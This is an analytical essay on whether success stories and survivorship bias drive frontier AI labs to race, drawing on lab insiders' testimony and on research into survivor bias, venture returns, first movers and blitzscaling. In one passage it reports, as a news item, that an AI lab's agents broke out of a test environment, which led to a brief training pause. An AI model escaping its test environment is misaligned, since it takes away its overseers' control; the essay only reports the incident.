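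Coxon's interview in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) is more measured. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He also said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He gave up money to say this, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, but he still held equity in OpenAI.

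Several colleagues backed Coxon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports two of the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that more senior employees are more concerned. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg also notes that the post's more than 100 million views do not make it more credible than earlier warnings that fewer people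 read.

Coxon had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement that lab employees released on 28 July 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who also signed it, reprints it in full in *Import AI 467*. The statement warns that automated AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. It blames the "intense competitive pressure" that discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. They want slowing down to be an option, but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

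A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the day of release (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Seventy signers left comments, many of which also blame the race. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that commercial pressures keep compounding, while safety gets only momentary attention. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but he had seen it pressure labs to cut corners.

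When the signers bring up history, they mostly use it to argue for caution. Ullas Gargi of Meta cites the treaties that protected the ozone layer. Alex Zhao of OpenAI recalls that the Manhattan Project tested a bomb despite a worry that it might ignite the atmosphere, and fears that a race with China will lead people to take similar risks. He doesn't mention that the physicists had calculated beforehand that this was extremely unlikely. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, imagines himself on the project and wonders whether he would have signed Szilard's petition, which shows that a precedent used to recruit for a lab can also lead someone to question the work.

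None of these insiders blames success stories. This is only modest evidence against the idea that the stories drive the labs' behavior, because people are not always aware of what influenced them. In the founder experiment, many participants explained their bets by citing persistence or creativity, even though the examples they saw were chosen at random.

The testimony is also subject to selection bias, because people who resign in protest are more likely to publish their views than people who are content. French-Owen's friendlier account is a useful check on this. Blaming competition is also convenient for a chief executive, because it places the cause outside the company. Leike instead blamed choices that OpenAI's leaders could have made differently.

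### Rival explanations for speed

Commercial pressure could also explain the timing of many decisions. Leike complained about the priority given to products, and by September 2026 Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation that Nolan reports could approach $2 trillion. A company in that position has reasons to release impressive models even if stories like Oppenheimer's don't influence its leaders.

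Even without success stories, competition could keep labs moving fast when they would all prefer to slow down. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios invoked in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two labs each get 3 points if both go slowly and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, a lab gets one more point by racing, so both race and end up with 1 point each instead of 3.

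But the points depend on what the leaders believe. If each lab subtracts 2 points for the danger its own racing adds to itself, it gets only 2 for racing alone and −1 when both race. Going slowly is then better whatever the rival does. A story that made the danger seem small could make racing the better choice again. Survivorship bias could encourage racing in this way, but this does not seem to have happened with the leaders of Anthropic, at least, since they talk about the danger constantly and race anyway.

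Labs also have some room to choose despite competition. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its training after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, and that Altman said the industry might have to pace development. The pause was short, and by 28 August OpenAI was training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Still, a recent shock changed the company's behaviour within days, and no one has shown that a story about the past has done as much.

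A lab that races because it fears a less careful rival can look from outside like one that simply wants customers. But the fear should ease if the lab can verify that its rivals are careful, whereas a lab that wants customers will race even against a perfectly safe competitor. Coxon's description of Anthropic fits the fear motive, and Marks names both. Success stories could increase the fear by casting a rival as Nazi Germany in the race for the bomb, but a rival's actual conduct could also increase it.

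Labs may also attract people who like risk and lose those who don't. Suppose a lab starts with 500 cautious employees and 500 bold ones, and each year 20 percent of the cautious and 10 percent of the bold leave. After three years, 256 cautious and about 365 bold employees remain, so the cautious share falls from 50 to 41 percent without anyone changing their mind. The public evidence for such sorting is thin. Leike and Coxon left, but Leike then joined Anthropic, and hundreds of employees who want the option to slow down have stayed. People who fear extinction but still work at a lab may be unusually willing to take risks, or may think leaving would make things worse.

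The stories could also shape a lab's culture through self-selection, without changing anyone's mind. If a founder describes a lab as the next Manhattan Project, some people will find that thrilling and apply, while others will find it alarming and work elsewhere.

Current evidence suggests that competition and commercial pressure explain the labs' speed better than success stories do. The stories may still affect who joins the labs and how comfortable those people feel about the work.

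### How to measure the effect of a story

None of this work isolates the effect of stories inside a frontier lab. The founder experiment used online workers, the fad model used simulated firms, and the insiders describe workplaces where stories, money and competition were all present.

A researcher could separate these influences by giving lab staff a memo that proposes launching a model before some safety tests are finished. Each person would receive one of four versions at random, with or without a story about a bold bet that paid off, and with or without news that a rival will launch next month. The researcher would record whether they approve the launch, how many more weeks of testing they want and how likely they think serious harm is. Comparing the versions would show how much the story and the rival each affect the answers, and whether the story matters only when a rival is about to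 launch. The study would need about 780 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in approval from 50 to 60 percent. Adding a version with a bold bet that failed would show whether the success matters or whether any vivid story from history has the same effect.

This design would miss any influence the stories had on who joined the lab. To measure that, a lab could randomly vary the wording of its job advertisements, then compare the applicants' attitudes to risk.

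Hypothetical memos are also easier to approve than real launches, so a researcher would want dated drafts and meeting notes from actual decisions. A precedent cited in the memo that argued for a launch may have influenced the decision, but one that first appears in the announcement probably didn't.

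## Why does risk look rewarding when only survivors are seen?

Researchers in the founder experiment chose one-sided examples on purpose, but business examples can become one-sided simply because failed firms drop out of view. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) explains how this can make a risky practice look profitable even if it has no effect on average performance. Vicarious learning means learning from other organisations' experience.

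### How failure removes the evidence

Suppose a practice makes results more extreme without making them better on average. Some firms that adopt it do very well and others do very badly. The worst performers go out of business or, as Krakovsky adds, change their approach, and either way information about what they tried becomes scarce. The firms that did very well can still be studied. Cautious firms rarely do badly enough to close, so leaving out the few that do hardly changes the average for cautious firms. An observer who compares the two sets of survivors finds that the risky firms do better and concludes that taking risks improves results.

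Some invented numbers show how large the illusion can be. Let performance follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and let a firm close if its performance falls below −1. A safe practice has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1. A risky practice has the same mean but a standard deviation of 3. The average performance of the survivors is then

μ + σ × φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α)), where α = (c − μ) / σ

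Here μ is the true mean of the practice, σ is its standard deviation and c is the threshold for failure, −1. α is the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations, and is negative when the threshold is below the mean. φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at α. Φ(α) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of α, which is the share of firms that fail, so 1 − Φ(α) is the share that survive. Everything after the plus sign is the amount by which the survivors' average exceeds the true mean, only because the failures are left out.

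For the safe practice, α is −1, the curve's height there is 0.242 and 84.1 percent of firms survive, so the bonus is 0.242 / 0.841, or 0.29. For the risky practice, α is −0.33, the height is 0.377 and 63.1 percent survive, so the ratio is 0.60. Multiplying by the standard deviation of 3 gives a bonus of 1.80. Risk inflates the survivors' average because failure removes more of the curve and the remaining results are more spread out.

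| Practice | True mean | Standard deviation | Survivors per 1,000 firms | Survivors' average | Average of closed firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 | 841 | 0.29 | −1.53 |
| Risky | 0 | 3 | 631 | 1.80 | −3.06 |
| Risky and harmful | −0.5 | 3 | 566 | 1.58 | −3.22 |

The risky practice in the last row makes the average firm worse off, yet its survivors still beat the safe survivors by a wide margin. Its true mean could fall to about −5.7 before its survivors looked no better than the safe ones, and at that mean about 94 percent of the firms that tried it would have closed.

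Denrell's argument also applies to practices that are not obvious gambles. He expects observers of surviving firms to overrate any practice that concentrates resources, compared with one that spreads them out. The same numbers show why. If every available project has a mean return of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, a firm that puts all its money into one project has a standard deviation of 3, while a firm that divides its money equally among nine independent projects has one of 3 / √9 = 1. Both firms chose from identical projects, but the survivors that bet on one project have an average return of 1.80, compared with 0.29 for the survivors that spread their money.

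A writer who interviewed the survivors would probably praise focus, as popular business books do when they advise companies to stick to a single core business. According to Krakovsky, Denrell replies that Kodak and Xerox were focused too. Companies filter their managers in a similar way, promoting those with good results and removing those with poor ones. An ambitious junior manager who imitates the people at the top may be copying gambles that ended other people's careers.

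### Why the very best may not be the most able

The illusion is stronger among the highest performers. In the example, only about one in 1,000 safe firms performs above 3, compared with 159 in 1,000 risky firms and 122 in 1,000 firms with the risky and harmful practice. A high performer has therefore almost certainly taken a large risk, but its success is very little evidence of whether the risk was a good one. Lists of people who changed the world, such as Zuckerberg's three inventors, consist entirely of these high performers.

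*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) explains a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which many firms compete to come first and each firm's performance has its own mean and spread. As the number of competitors grows, the mean matters less, until the winner is likely to be the firm with the widest spread. Weak firms then have a reason to take excessive risks, because they could not finish first any other way.

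In March's model, the winner may be no better than anyone else. In 2012, Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that the winner can be less skilled, on average, than the firms just below it. Their model adds a rich-get-richer process, in which early success brings attention or money that produces more success. The strength of this process varies a great deal from case to case, while skill varies only a little. Firms reach the very top only where early luck compounds, and there luck counts for much more than skill. Skilled firms whose luck did not compound can still do well, but they end up a little lower, so the runners-up have the highest expected skill.

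Pop music seems to fit this pattern. Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top 20 hit could expect their next single to reach only about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had reached between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more average ones, would pull the top acts back towards the rest, but in the simple bell-curve case it would not put them behind acts they had just beaten. However, chart position is only a rough measure of talent, and a follow-up single may do badly because the public has tired of a novelty.

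How much an extreme result reveals about skill depends on what kind of luck produced it. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, use a simple model in which half of all firms have a skill of 1 and half a skill of 0, and performance is skill plus luck. If luck follows a bell curve, a performance of 5 is very hard to reach without skill. If luck has a long tail, meaning that enormous strokes of fortune are rare but not absurdly so, an extra point of skill hardly matters to a firm that needed an enormous stroke anyway. Bayes' rule turns their set-up into the following probabilities:

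| Firm's performance | Chance it is skilled, bell-curve luck | Chance it is skilled, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50.5% |

When luck has a long tail, a good result is a better sign of skill than a spectacular one, and a performance of 100 is barely more informative than a coin toss.

Denrell and colleagues then simulated 50 firms, replacing the worst-performing 10 percent in every period. When each firm drew long-tailed luck once and kept it for life, the proportion of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back towards half. Firms that had lasted 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had lasted 20. But when firms drew new luck every period, the proportion of skilled firms kept rising, even with long tails, because early luck didn't carry over and each period tested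 the firms again. Long survival is therefore much better evidence of ability when a firm has had to prove itself repeatedly than when one early windfall has sustained it ever since.

In some settings, the very top performers do deserve their reputation. Liu and Tsay repeatedly asked academics to choose the better of two papers, and compared the votes with how often other researchers had cited each paper. In management, 680 people cast 6,254 votes. Papers with 250 to 400 citations did worse than some papers with fewer, but the most cited papers did well. Liu and Tsay suggest that the rich-get-richer process is equally strong for every paper in a field, so a paper needs both early luck and real quality to reach the top. Voters may also have favoured papers they had heard of, which would raise the scores of the most cited ones. Whether the most successful frontier lab is likely to be the ablest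 likewise depends partly on whether every lab had a similar chance to turn an early lead into money, staff and computing power.

### Forecasters who call the big one

People who bet on the future often point to a surprising prediction that came true. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation from *The Wall Street Journal*.

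In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview about the work, Denrell (2013) describes the analyst who correctly called the most unusual events, six in all. That analyst had the worst overall record in the survey, with forecasts that missed the actual figures by 41.5 percent, compared with an average of 17.4 percent for everyone else. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, came closest in the last period of the data by predicting high inflation when the consensus was low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans, which suggested to him that people had money to spend. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

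The likely reason is that someone inclined to make one extreme forecast is inclined to make others. If two of 20 quarters bring a crisis, an alarmist who predicts one every quarter is right twice, while a steady forecaster who never predicts one is right 18 times. Anyone who looks back only at the crises will give the alarmist a perfect score and the steady forecaster zero.

But the consequences of a forecast matter as well as its accuracy. If failing to prepare for a crisis does more than nine times as much harm as preparing for one that never comes, following the alarmist's advice does less harm overall, despite the false alarms. Denrell's interviewer made a similar point about investing, where one hit can bring a huge gain. Denrell agreed, but said that people who rely heavily on the person who had the hit probably won't come out ahead. His claim is about typical investors and does not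 rule out a bet whose rare gains are large enough to cover its losses.

Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, objected that the forecasts ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, that the data were old by the time the study attracted attention, and that the researchers used an unfamiliar measure of accuracy. It also suggested, without evidence, that they might have picked a period that suited them. The laboratory results support the same conclusion as the field data, but three years is a short time to observe unusual events, and the most quotable figure concerns a single analyst. The study makes a strong case against trusting somebody because of one or two surprising predictions that came true, but gives much weaker support to Denrell's broader statement in the interview that successful bold predictions do not signal competence "at all".

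Denrell makes an exception for Nate Silver, who correctly predicted all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election. He thought Silver was probably a good forecaster, partly because Silver's predictions were similar to other people's but more precise. Denrell also accepts that in some fields the winner really is the best. Nobody wins the Olympic 100 metres by luck alone, because runners need great skill even to qualify. He thinks startups are much less like sprinting than people assume.

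### When the argument fails

Denrell's argument depends on failures disappearing from view. In the worked example, the apparent advantage of the risky practice would shrink from 1.51 to 0.56 if an observer could see half of the closed firms, and disappear if they could see all of them. Partial records may not be enough, because the observer would have to see about 58 percent of the failures before the harmful practice stopped looking better than the safe one.

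Some people do have records that include failures. An investor who keeps the accounts of every company in a portfolio can calculate an average that includes the losses. Failed rocket launches are also hard to hide. Anyone can look up SpaceX's first three launches, which all failed, but rocket companies that ran out of money before launching anything are easier to miss.

Having the records does not mean people will use them. When Denrell asked some experts on best practice whether they had studied failures, they said they hadn't "because we're interested in success". *Chance neglect in performance judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) describes a second problem, found in experiments with 1,387 people in China and the United States. Many participants underestimated how often guessing would succeed at tasks such as predicting the sex of an unborn child, where a guess is right about half the time.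 Someone who makes that mistake can see every failure and still be impressed by a method that does no better than guessing.

For risk to look rewarding, failure also has to remove the case from view. A firm with enough money may survive almost any loss, and its bad years then stay in its accounts alongside the good ones. If firms in the example closed only below −10, the risky survivors' average would be about 0.005, almost the same as the true mean. Journalists and authors might still write mainly about the winners, but that is a separate filter, which a researcher could avoid by using the accounts instead of the books.

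Sometimes a risky practice does raise the average. Suppose its true mean is 0.5 instead of 0, with the same standard deviation of 3. Its survivors average 2.03, against 0.29 for the safe practice. An observer who sees only survivors would be right that the risky practice is better but would put its benefit at 1.74 instead of 0.5. Looking only at survivors also understates dependable improvements. If a practice raises the mean by 0.5 and leaves the standard deviation at 1, its survivors average 0.64, so the benefit appears to be only 0.35. That is far less than the apparent benefit of a risky practice that doesn't raise the mean at all.

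Counting survivors instead of averaging their results can produce the reverse error. If a risky practice has a mean result of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3, 69 percent of the firms using it survive, compared with 84 percent of the safe ones. The risky practice is better on average but becomes rarer over time, so someone who judges practices by how many old firms use them would think it a mistake. Denrell and colleagues point out that selection can work against the practice with the highest average performance if its results vary too much.

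Personal experience can also make people too cautious. Denrell has studied the hot stove effect, in which someone whose first experience with an option is bad avoids it and so never learns that it is usually fine. A manager may well be exposed both to other people's successes, which can make a risk look better than it is, and to early failures of their own, which can make it look worse.

### What a success can still tell an observer

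An observer who knows how cases were lost can correct for it, much as Wald did with aircraft. Say that 1,000 firms adopted the risky practice, 631 survived with an average performance of 1.80, and firms close below −1. If performance follows a bell curve, a survival rate of 63.1 percent means that the threshold lies one third of a standard deviation below the mean:

μ − σ/3 = −1

The formula for the survivors' average gives a second equation:

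μ + 0.6σ = 1.80

Subtracting one from the other gives 0.933σ = 2.80. The standard deviation is therefore 3 and the true mean is 0, so the observer can tell, without examining any failed firms, that the practice is useless. The calculation requires knowing how many firms started, the threshold and the shape of the distribution. Real firms close at different levels of performance, and a long tail would make the calculation inaccurate, so in practice the answer would be a range.

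A single success is weak evidence about the odds when we don't know how many people tried, but it still proves that something can be done. One working aeroplane proved that powered flight was possible, however many other designs had crashed. A success can also show in detail how a method works, which engineers can then test for themselves.

In the example, a performance above 3 occurs in 159 of 1,000 firms if the risky practice is harmless and in 122 of 1,000 if it is harmful. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely, then saw one firm perform above 3, should put the chance that the practice is harmless at about 57 percent. Three such successes in a row would raise it to about 69 percent, if each firm's luck was independent and the observer had picked the three firms before knowing how they would do. If a biographer had picked them because they succeeded, the three successes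 would add almost no evidence that the practice is harmless.

Copying the successful can still be reasonable. In a computer simulation of people trying to climb a ranking, Livan (2019), in *Don’t follow the leader*, found that imitating top performers raised overall welfare but also increased inequality. Liu and De Rond (2016), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, observe that better performers are often more skilled, so judging skill by results saves effort and is frequently right. They suggest deciding how far to trust that shortcut by comparing the harm of mistaking luck for skill with the harm of mistaking skill for luck. A shop that copies a rival's window display loses little if the rival was merely lucky, because it can soon change the display back.

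## What does the record of startups show once failures are counted?

Denrell's theory predicts that missing failures will make risky strategies look better than they are. Several researchers have tracked down missing firms or estimated what became of them. When these firms are counted, the typical result is much worse than it is among the survivors, but the average can stay high because a few enormous winners make up for many losses.

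### Does the first firm win?

Many managers believe in a first-mover advantage, a lasting lead for the first firm to sell a new kind of product. By the early 1990s the evidence for it looked strong, and much of it came from PIMS, a large business database in which self-described pioneers held 29 percent of their markets on average. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out that the database left out businesses that had closed and relied on one person at each business to report whether it had been a pioneer. Fifty-two percent of the businesses described themselves as pioneers, including several competitors in the same market.

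Golder and Tellis identified the first firm to sell in each of 36 product categories, from canned milk to camcorders, using what people had written when each product was new. Their sources were 450 articles and 125 books. They counted one of these pioneers as a failure if its original brand had disappeared from the category.

| Group | Failed | Average market share | Lead their category |
|---|---|---|---|
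| Pioneers in all 36 categories | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| Pioneers in 17 recent consumer categories | 53% | 6% | 6% |
| Pioneers in 7 categories known for a famous pioneer | 29% | 21% | 29% |
| Early leaders in all 36 categories | 8% | 28% | 53% |
| Self-described pioneers in PIMS | Left out | 29% | Almost half |

The 19 pioneers that survived had an average share of 19 percent. Including the 17 that failed, each with a share of zero, lowers the average to 10 percent. Omitting the failures therefore accounts for about half of the gap between 10 percent and the survey figure.

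Golder and Tellis think most of the other half comes from firms that people wrongly remember as pioneers. When Xerox entered the copier market in 1959, *Business Week* counted about 30 manufacturers already there, yet Xerox is the usual example of a pioneer in copying machines. In the 1960s, *Financial World* praised Howard Johnson's as a "pioneer in restaurant franchising", a description modern readers would take to mean McDonald's. A firm that comes to dominate a market can get the credit for starting it, which makes being first look like a good way to succeed.

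The seven categories with famous pioneers give a rough idea of how choosing well-known cases affects the results. Their pioneers failed about half as often as those in the recent consumer categories and had more than three times the market share. However, the sample is very small, with only seven categories and two failed pioneers.

The early leaders did far better than the pioneers and entered 13 years later on average. This doesn't show that waiting helps, because Golder and Tellis define an early leader as the firm with the largest share when the market starts to grow quickly. The group therefore leaves out firms that entered late and failed.

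Golder and Tellis give no failure rate for ordinary latecomers, so their figures can't show that going first is worse than going fifth, either. A 1985 study by Glazer, which they cite, makes a fairer comparison using Iowa newspapers from 1836 to 1976. The first newspaper outlasted the second in markets that succeeded, but the two lasted equally long when Glazer included the markets that failed.

Golder and Tellis probably still miss some failures. They chose only well-established products, so a firm that pioneered something nobody wanted could not appear. They may also count some successes as failures, because they measured market share instead of profit. Half of the pioneers in the postwar categories led for five years or less, and some may have made a good profit in that time and left the market willingly.

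How well pioneers do also depends on the kind of product. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a later study of 36 categories, found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could benefit from newer technology. They did better where customers cared about variety and worse where quality mattered more. AI models seem closer to the kind of product where pioneers do worse, since a rival that trains its model a year later can use better chips and anything the first lab has published.

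### What venture investors earn

Cochrane (2005), in *The risk and return of venture capital*, addresses the problem of missing prices. Venture capitalists buy stakes in young private companies, which have no daily share price. Outsiders learn what a stake is worth only when the company lists on a stock exchange, is sold or raises more money, and all of these are more likely when it is doing well. A company that makes little progress for years produces no new price, so an average of the available prices is too high.

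Cochrane gives an extreme example in which every company goes public as soon as its value has grown tenfold. Every recorded return is then tenfold, regardless of how companies that haven't gone public are doing, so the returns contain information only about the threshold. However, the speed at which companies reach the threshold contains information about all of them.

Say that 10 percent of companies are above the bar after one year. Perhaps the typical company nearly triples in value every year. Or perhaps the typical company goes nowhere, but results vary so much that a tenth of companies do spectacularly well. If the logarithm of a company's value follows a bell curve, the two explanations give different predictions for the second year. With fast typical growth, about 42 percent of the original companies should be worth at least ten times their starting value by then. With no typical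 growth and a huge spread, the figure is about 18 percent. (Both figures ignore the complication that some companies have already left the sample.)

Real companies reached an exit or went out of business slowly, year after year, which fits low typical growth and a huge spread. Cochrane fitted a more detailed version of this model to venture investments up to June 2000:

| Measure | Companies that listed or sold | All companies, estimated |
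|---|---|---|
| Average return | 698% | 59% a year |
| Average log return | 108% | 15% a year |
| Standard deviation of returns | 3,282% | 107% a year |

The log return is the natural logarithm of how many times the investment has multiplied. It gives less weight to giant gains and is closer to what happens to a typical company. The fall from 698 to 59 is only partly due to selection, because the larger figure covers the whole period from investment to exit, while the smaller one is an annual rate.

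A return of 59 percent a year is still very high, and it comes from the spread. In a model like Cochrane's, if log returns have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

median multiple = e^μ and average multiple = e^(μ + σ²/2)

With μ at 0 and σ at 1, the median company ends the year worth what it was at the start. Companies gain 65 percent on average, because e^0.5 is 1.65, but only about 31 percent of them do that well. After five such years, the median would still be unchanged and the average would be about 12 times the original stake, which only 13 percent of companies would reach.

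Even among companies that went public or were sold, 15 percent lost money for their investors, according to a summary of an early draft of Cochrane's paper. The summary was published by SSTI, an organisation that promotes technology-based economic development. The most likely return for these companies was about 25 percent, far below the average of 698 percent.

Cochrane checked whether the internet boom explained his results. They changed little when he left out everything after 1997, or when he treated every company still private in June 2000 as worthless. He also found similarly large and volatile returns among the smallest companies on the Nasdaq, so such high averages are not unique to venture capital.

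People who invest through a venture fund earn less than the fund's investments return, because managers often take 2 to 3 percent a year in fees and 20 to 30 percent of the profits. Cochrane cites Kaplan and Schoar, who found that the average fund returned about as much as the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He also cites Chen and colleagues, who studied 148 funds that had already been liquidated and recommended putting only 9 percent of a portfolio into venture capital because returns varied so much.

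### What founders receive

A founder usually has only one company, while a fund owns many. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2010) calculated what venture-backed founders received over 20 years. The average was $5.8 million at exit, but almost three quarters of founders got nothing and a few got more than a billion dollars.

Hall and Woodward then compared this gamble with a safe salaried job, since founders accept less than the market wage while they wait for an exit. For a founder with a standard degree of caution (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two), the gamble was worth only slightly more than zero.

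A simplified example makes this less surprising. Suppose a founder has $1 million in savings, a 25 percent chance of receiving $23.2 million and a 75 percent chance of receiving nothing. Her average payoff is $5.8 million. Someone with that degree of caution judges a gamble by the average of 1 divided by her wealth, and wants it to be as low as possible:

0.75 × 1/1 + 0.25 × 1/24.2 = 0.76

Having about $1.3 million for certain would give her the same score. The gamble is therefore worth about $315,000 to her, and a few years of low pay could use that up.

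Hall and Woodward counted only cash, which leaves out other benefits a founder may value, such as independence or finding it easier to get a good job later. But their figures cover only founders who had raised venture capital, which most people who start a company never do.

These results complicate Altman's advice that most people overestimate risk and underestimate reward. An investor like Altman, with stakes in hundreds of companies, can expect something closer to the average return, while a founder with one company will most likely get nothing. The same startup can be a good bet for Altman, a poor one for the founder he is advising, and an even worse one for people who have no stake in it.

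### The case for growing very fast

Hoffman and Yeh (2019) make the best-known argument for speed in *The Blitzscaling Basics*. Reid Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn and is a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, and Chris Yeh is an entrepreneur and writer. They define blitzscaling as putting speed ahead of efficiency under uncertainty. A company that does it hires quickly, wastes money and commits to decisions that may be wrong, because being slow would do it more harm.

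Hoffman and Yeh's argument for blitzscaling relies on a feedback loop they call first-scaler advantage. Once a company is visibly the largest in its market, good employees want to join it and investors want to fund it, which helps it grow further. Hoffman and Yeh think blitzscaling is rational if the prize is big enough and the competition for it intense enough, and they admit that the risks are massive. Yeh told Sales & Marketing Management that some businesses, such as the California restaurant the French Laundry, do perfectly well at a reasonable size.

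Hoffman does not claim that the first firm to enter a market wins. In an interview on Greylock's *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup* podcast, he said, "Not first mover, but first to scale." This fits what Golder and Tellis found about early leaders, but it has the same weakness, because a company can decide to spend heavily on growth but can't decide to scale first. If five rivals blitzscale in a market with room for one, four of them will lose even though they followed the advice.

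Hoffman and Yeh's examples cannot show how often that happens, because even their cautionary tales are about survivors. One of their successes is Amazon, whose revenue grew from $5.1 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999. Oracle grew so recklessly around 1990 that it nearly went bankrupt, but it recovered. Tumblr, which they contrast with the more valuable Twitter, sold for $1 billion. They do write that luck always plays a larger role than founders, investors and journalists like to admit.

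In *The fundamental problem with Silicon Valley's favorite growth strategy* (2019), the publisher and investor Tim O'Reilly suggests that blitzscaling is "survivorship bias masquerading as a strategy". His example is PayPal, where Hoffman worked in 2000. The company was growing by 5 percent a day, but it was paying its users' credit card fees and losing money quickly. It then found a way to charge businesses, and eBay bought it for $1.5 billion. O'Reilly points to the hundreds or thousands of internet companies that never worked out how to make money, but he doesn't count them or compare them with companies that grew more slowly in the same years.

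O'Reilly is more persuasive about the winners. Google raised only $36 million before it went public, and was already very profitable by then. Facebook raised far more but apparently ran close to breakeven from fairly early on. O'Reilly thinks these companies grew fast because their products were good, and that heavy spending to win customers had little to do with it. If he is right, the famous successes never used the strategy people credit them with.

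Part of this dispute is about definitions. Hoffman and Yeh never say that a company must lose money to blitzscale, and they mention that Google and Microsoft could pay for growth out of rising revenue. But if every company that grew very quickly counts as having blitzscaled, nearly every very large company will count, and the advice becomes hard to test.

O'Reilly also selects his cases. His examples of patient growth include Mailchimp, Atlassian and his own publishing company, all of which did well, and he doesn't say how many companies that took the same approach closed. Both sides also have money at stake. Greylock invests in companies that hope to grow very large, while O'Reilly's investment firm runs a programme for companies that prefer to become profitable first. His partner at the firm, Bryce Roberts, put the odds that a venture-backed startup becomes a unicorn at 0.07 percent. At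 those odds, a fund that picked 100 of these startups at random would have about a 7 percent chance of owning at least one unicorn.

### Startups that scaled early

Lee and Kim (2024) compared startups that scaled early with those that scaled later, using 6.3 million job advertisements from more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010. Their sample includes companies that closed. Companies do not announce when they begin to scale (Strategic Management Society, *Ready to scale your startup*), so Lee and Kim used the date each one first advertised for a manager or a salesperson.

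The average startup began to scale after four years. According to Knowledge at Wharton, startups that scaled within 6 to 12 months of founding were 20 to 40 percent more likely to fail. If 50 out of 100 startups would otherwise fail, 60 to 70 would fail after scaling that early. Lee and Kim found no evidence that startups that scaled early were more likely to list on the stock market or find a buyer.

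A startup that waits to scale may give competitors time to copy it, while one that scales early may commit itself to a product or business model that doesn't work. Startups that scaled early were less likely to run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. They seem to have spent money on growth before finding out whether their product or business model worked.

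This is much better evidence than a list of famous companies, but it does not prove scaling early caused the extra failures. Startups with impatient investors or overconfident founders may hire salespeople sooner and also fail more often for other reasons. Early hiring also differs somewhat from what Hoffman and Yeh recommend. In the usual sequence they describe, a company makes sure people want its product before it blitzscales.

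The way Lee and Kim measure success also leaves out what blitzscalers care about most. A sale for $20 million and a listing at $20 billion both count as one successful exit. Suppose that 10 percent of patient startups reach an exit, 50 percent fail and the other 40 percent survive as small businesses worth 1 unit each. Among fast startups, 10 percent also reach an exit, but 65 percent fail and only 25 percent survive. If a patient startup's exit is worth 20 units, the average values are

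patient: 0.10 × 20 + 0.40 × 1 = 2.40

fast: 0.10 × X + 0.25 × 1

The fast strategy breaks even when X, the value of its exits, is 21.5. Its exits would need to be only 7.5 percent larger to make up for 30 percent more failures. Lee and Kim's results are therefore a strong warning to a founder who wants the company to survive. They are much less useful to an investor who cares about the average, unless the investor also knows how large the exits were.

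Lee accepts that speed can make sense where a company has to dominate its market to have any advantage, but he doubts that many businesses are like that. The usual examples of such companies are Uber and DoorDash. He notes that both took more than ten years to become profitable, and that low interest rates helped them raise money cheaply until then.

### Good ideas in failed companies

Counting failures shows how often companies fail, but a company with a good idea can still fail. In 2000 Sunil Paul filed a patent for ways to use satellite positioning for on-demand car sharing, but he decided it was too early to start a company because few phones had the technology. In 2012 he launched Sidecar, which let ordinary people give paid rides in their own cars. Lyft followed about three months later, and Uber announced its own version the day before Lyft's launch. By 2015 Sidecar had closed. It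 had raised $35.5 million, compared with $2 billion for Lyft and $7.3 billion for Uber.

Sidecar was right that people would ride in strangers' cars, so its closure was poor evidence against the product. Its failure also supports Hoffman and Yeh more than O'Reilly, who tells the story. Paul sought permission from regulators while Uber pressed ahead, and he had much less money. Cautious companies that failed can also be missing from the record, and including them sometimes makes boldness look better. But Google had raised almost exactly the same amount as Sidecar when it went public, so a small budget does not prevent success in every market.

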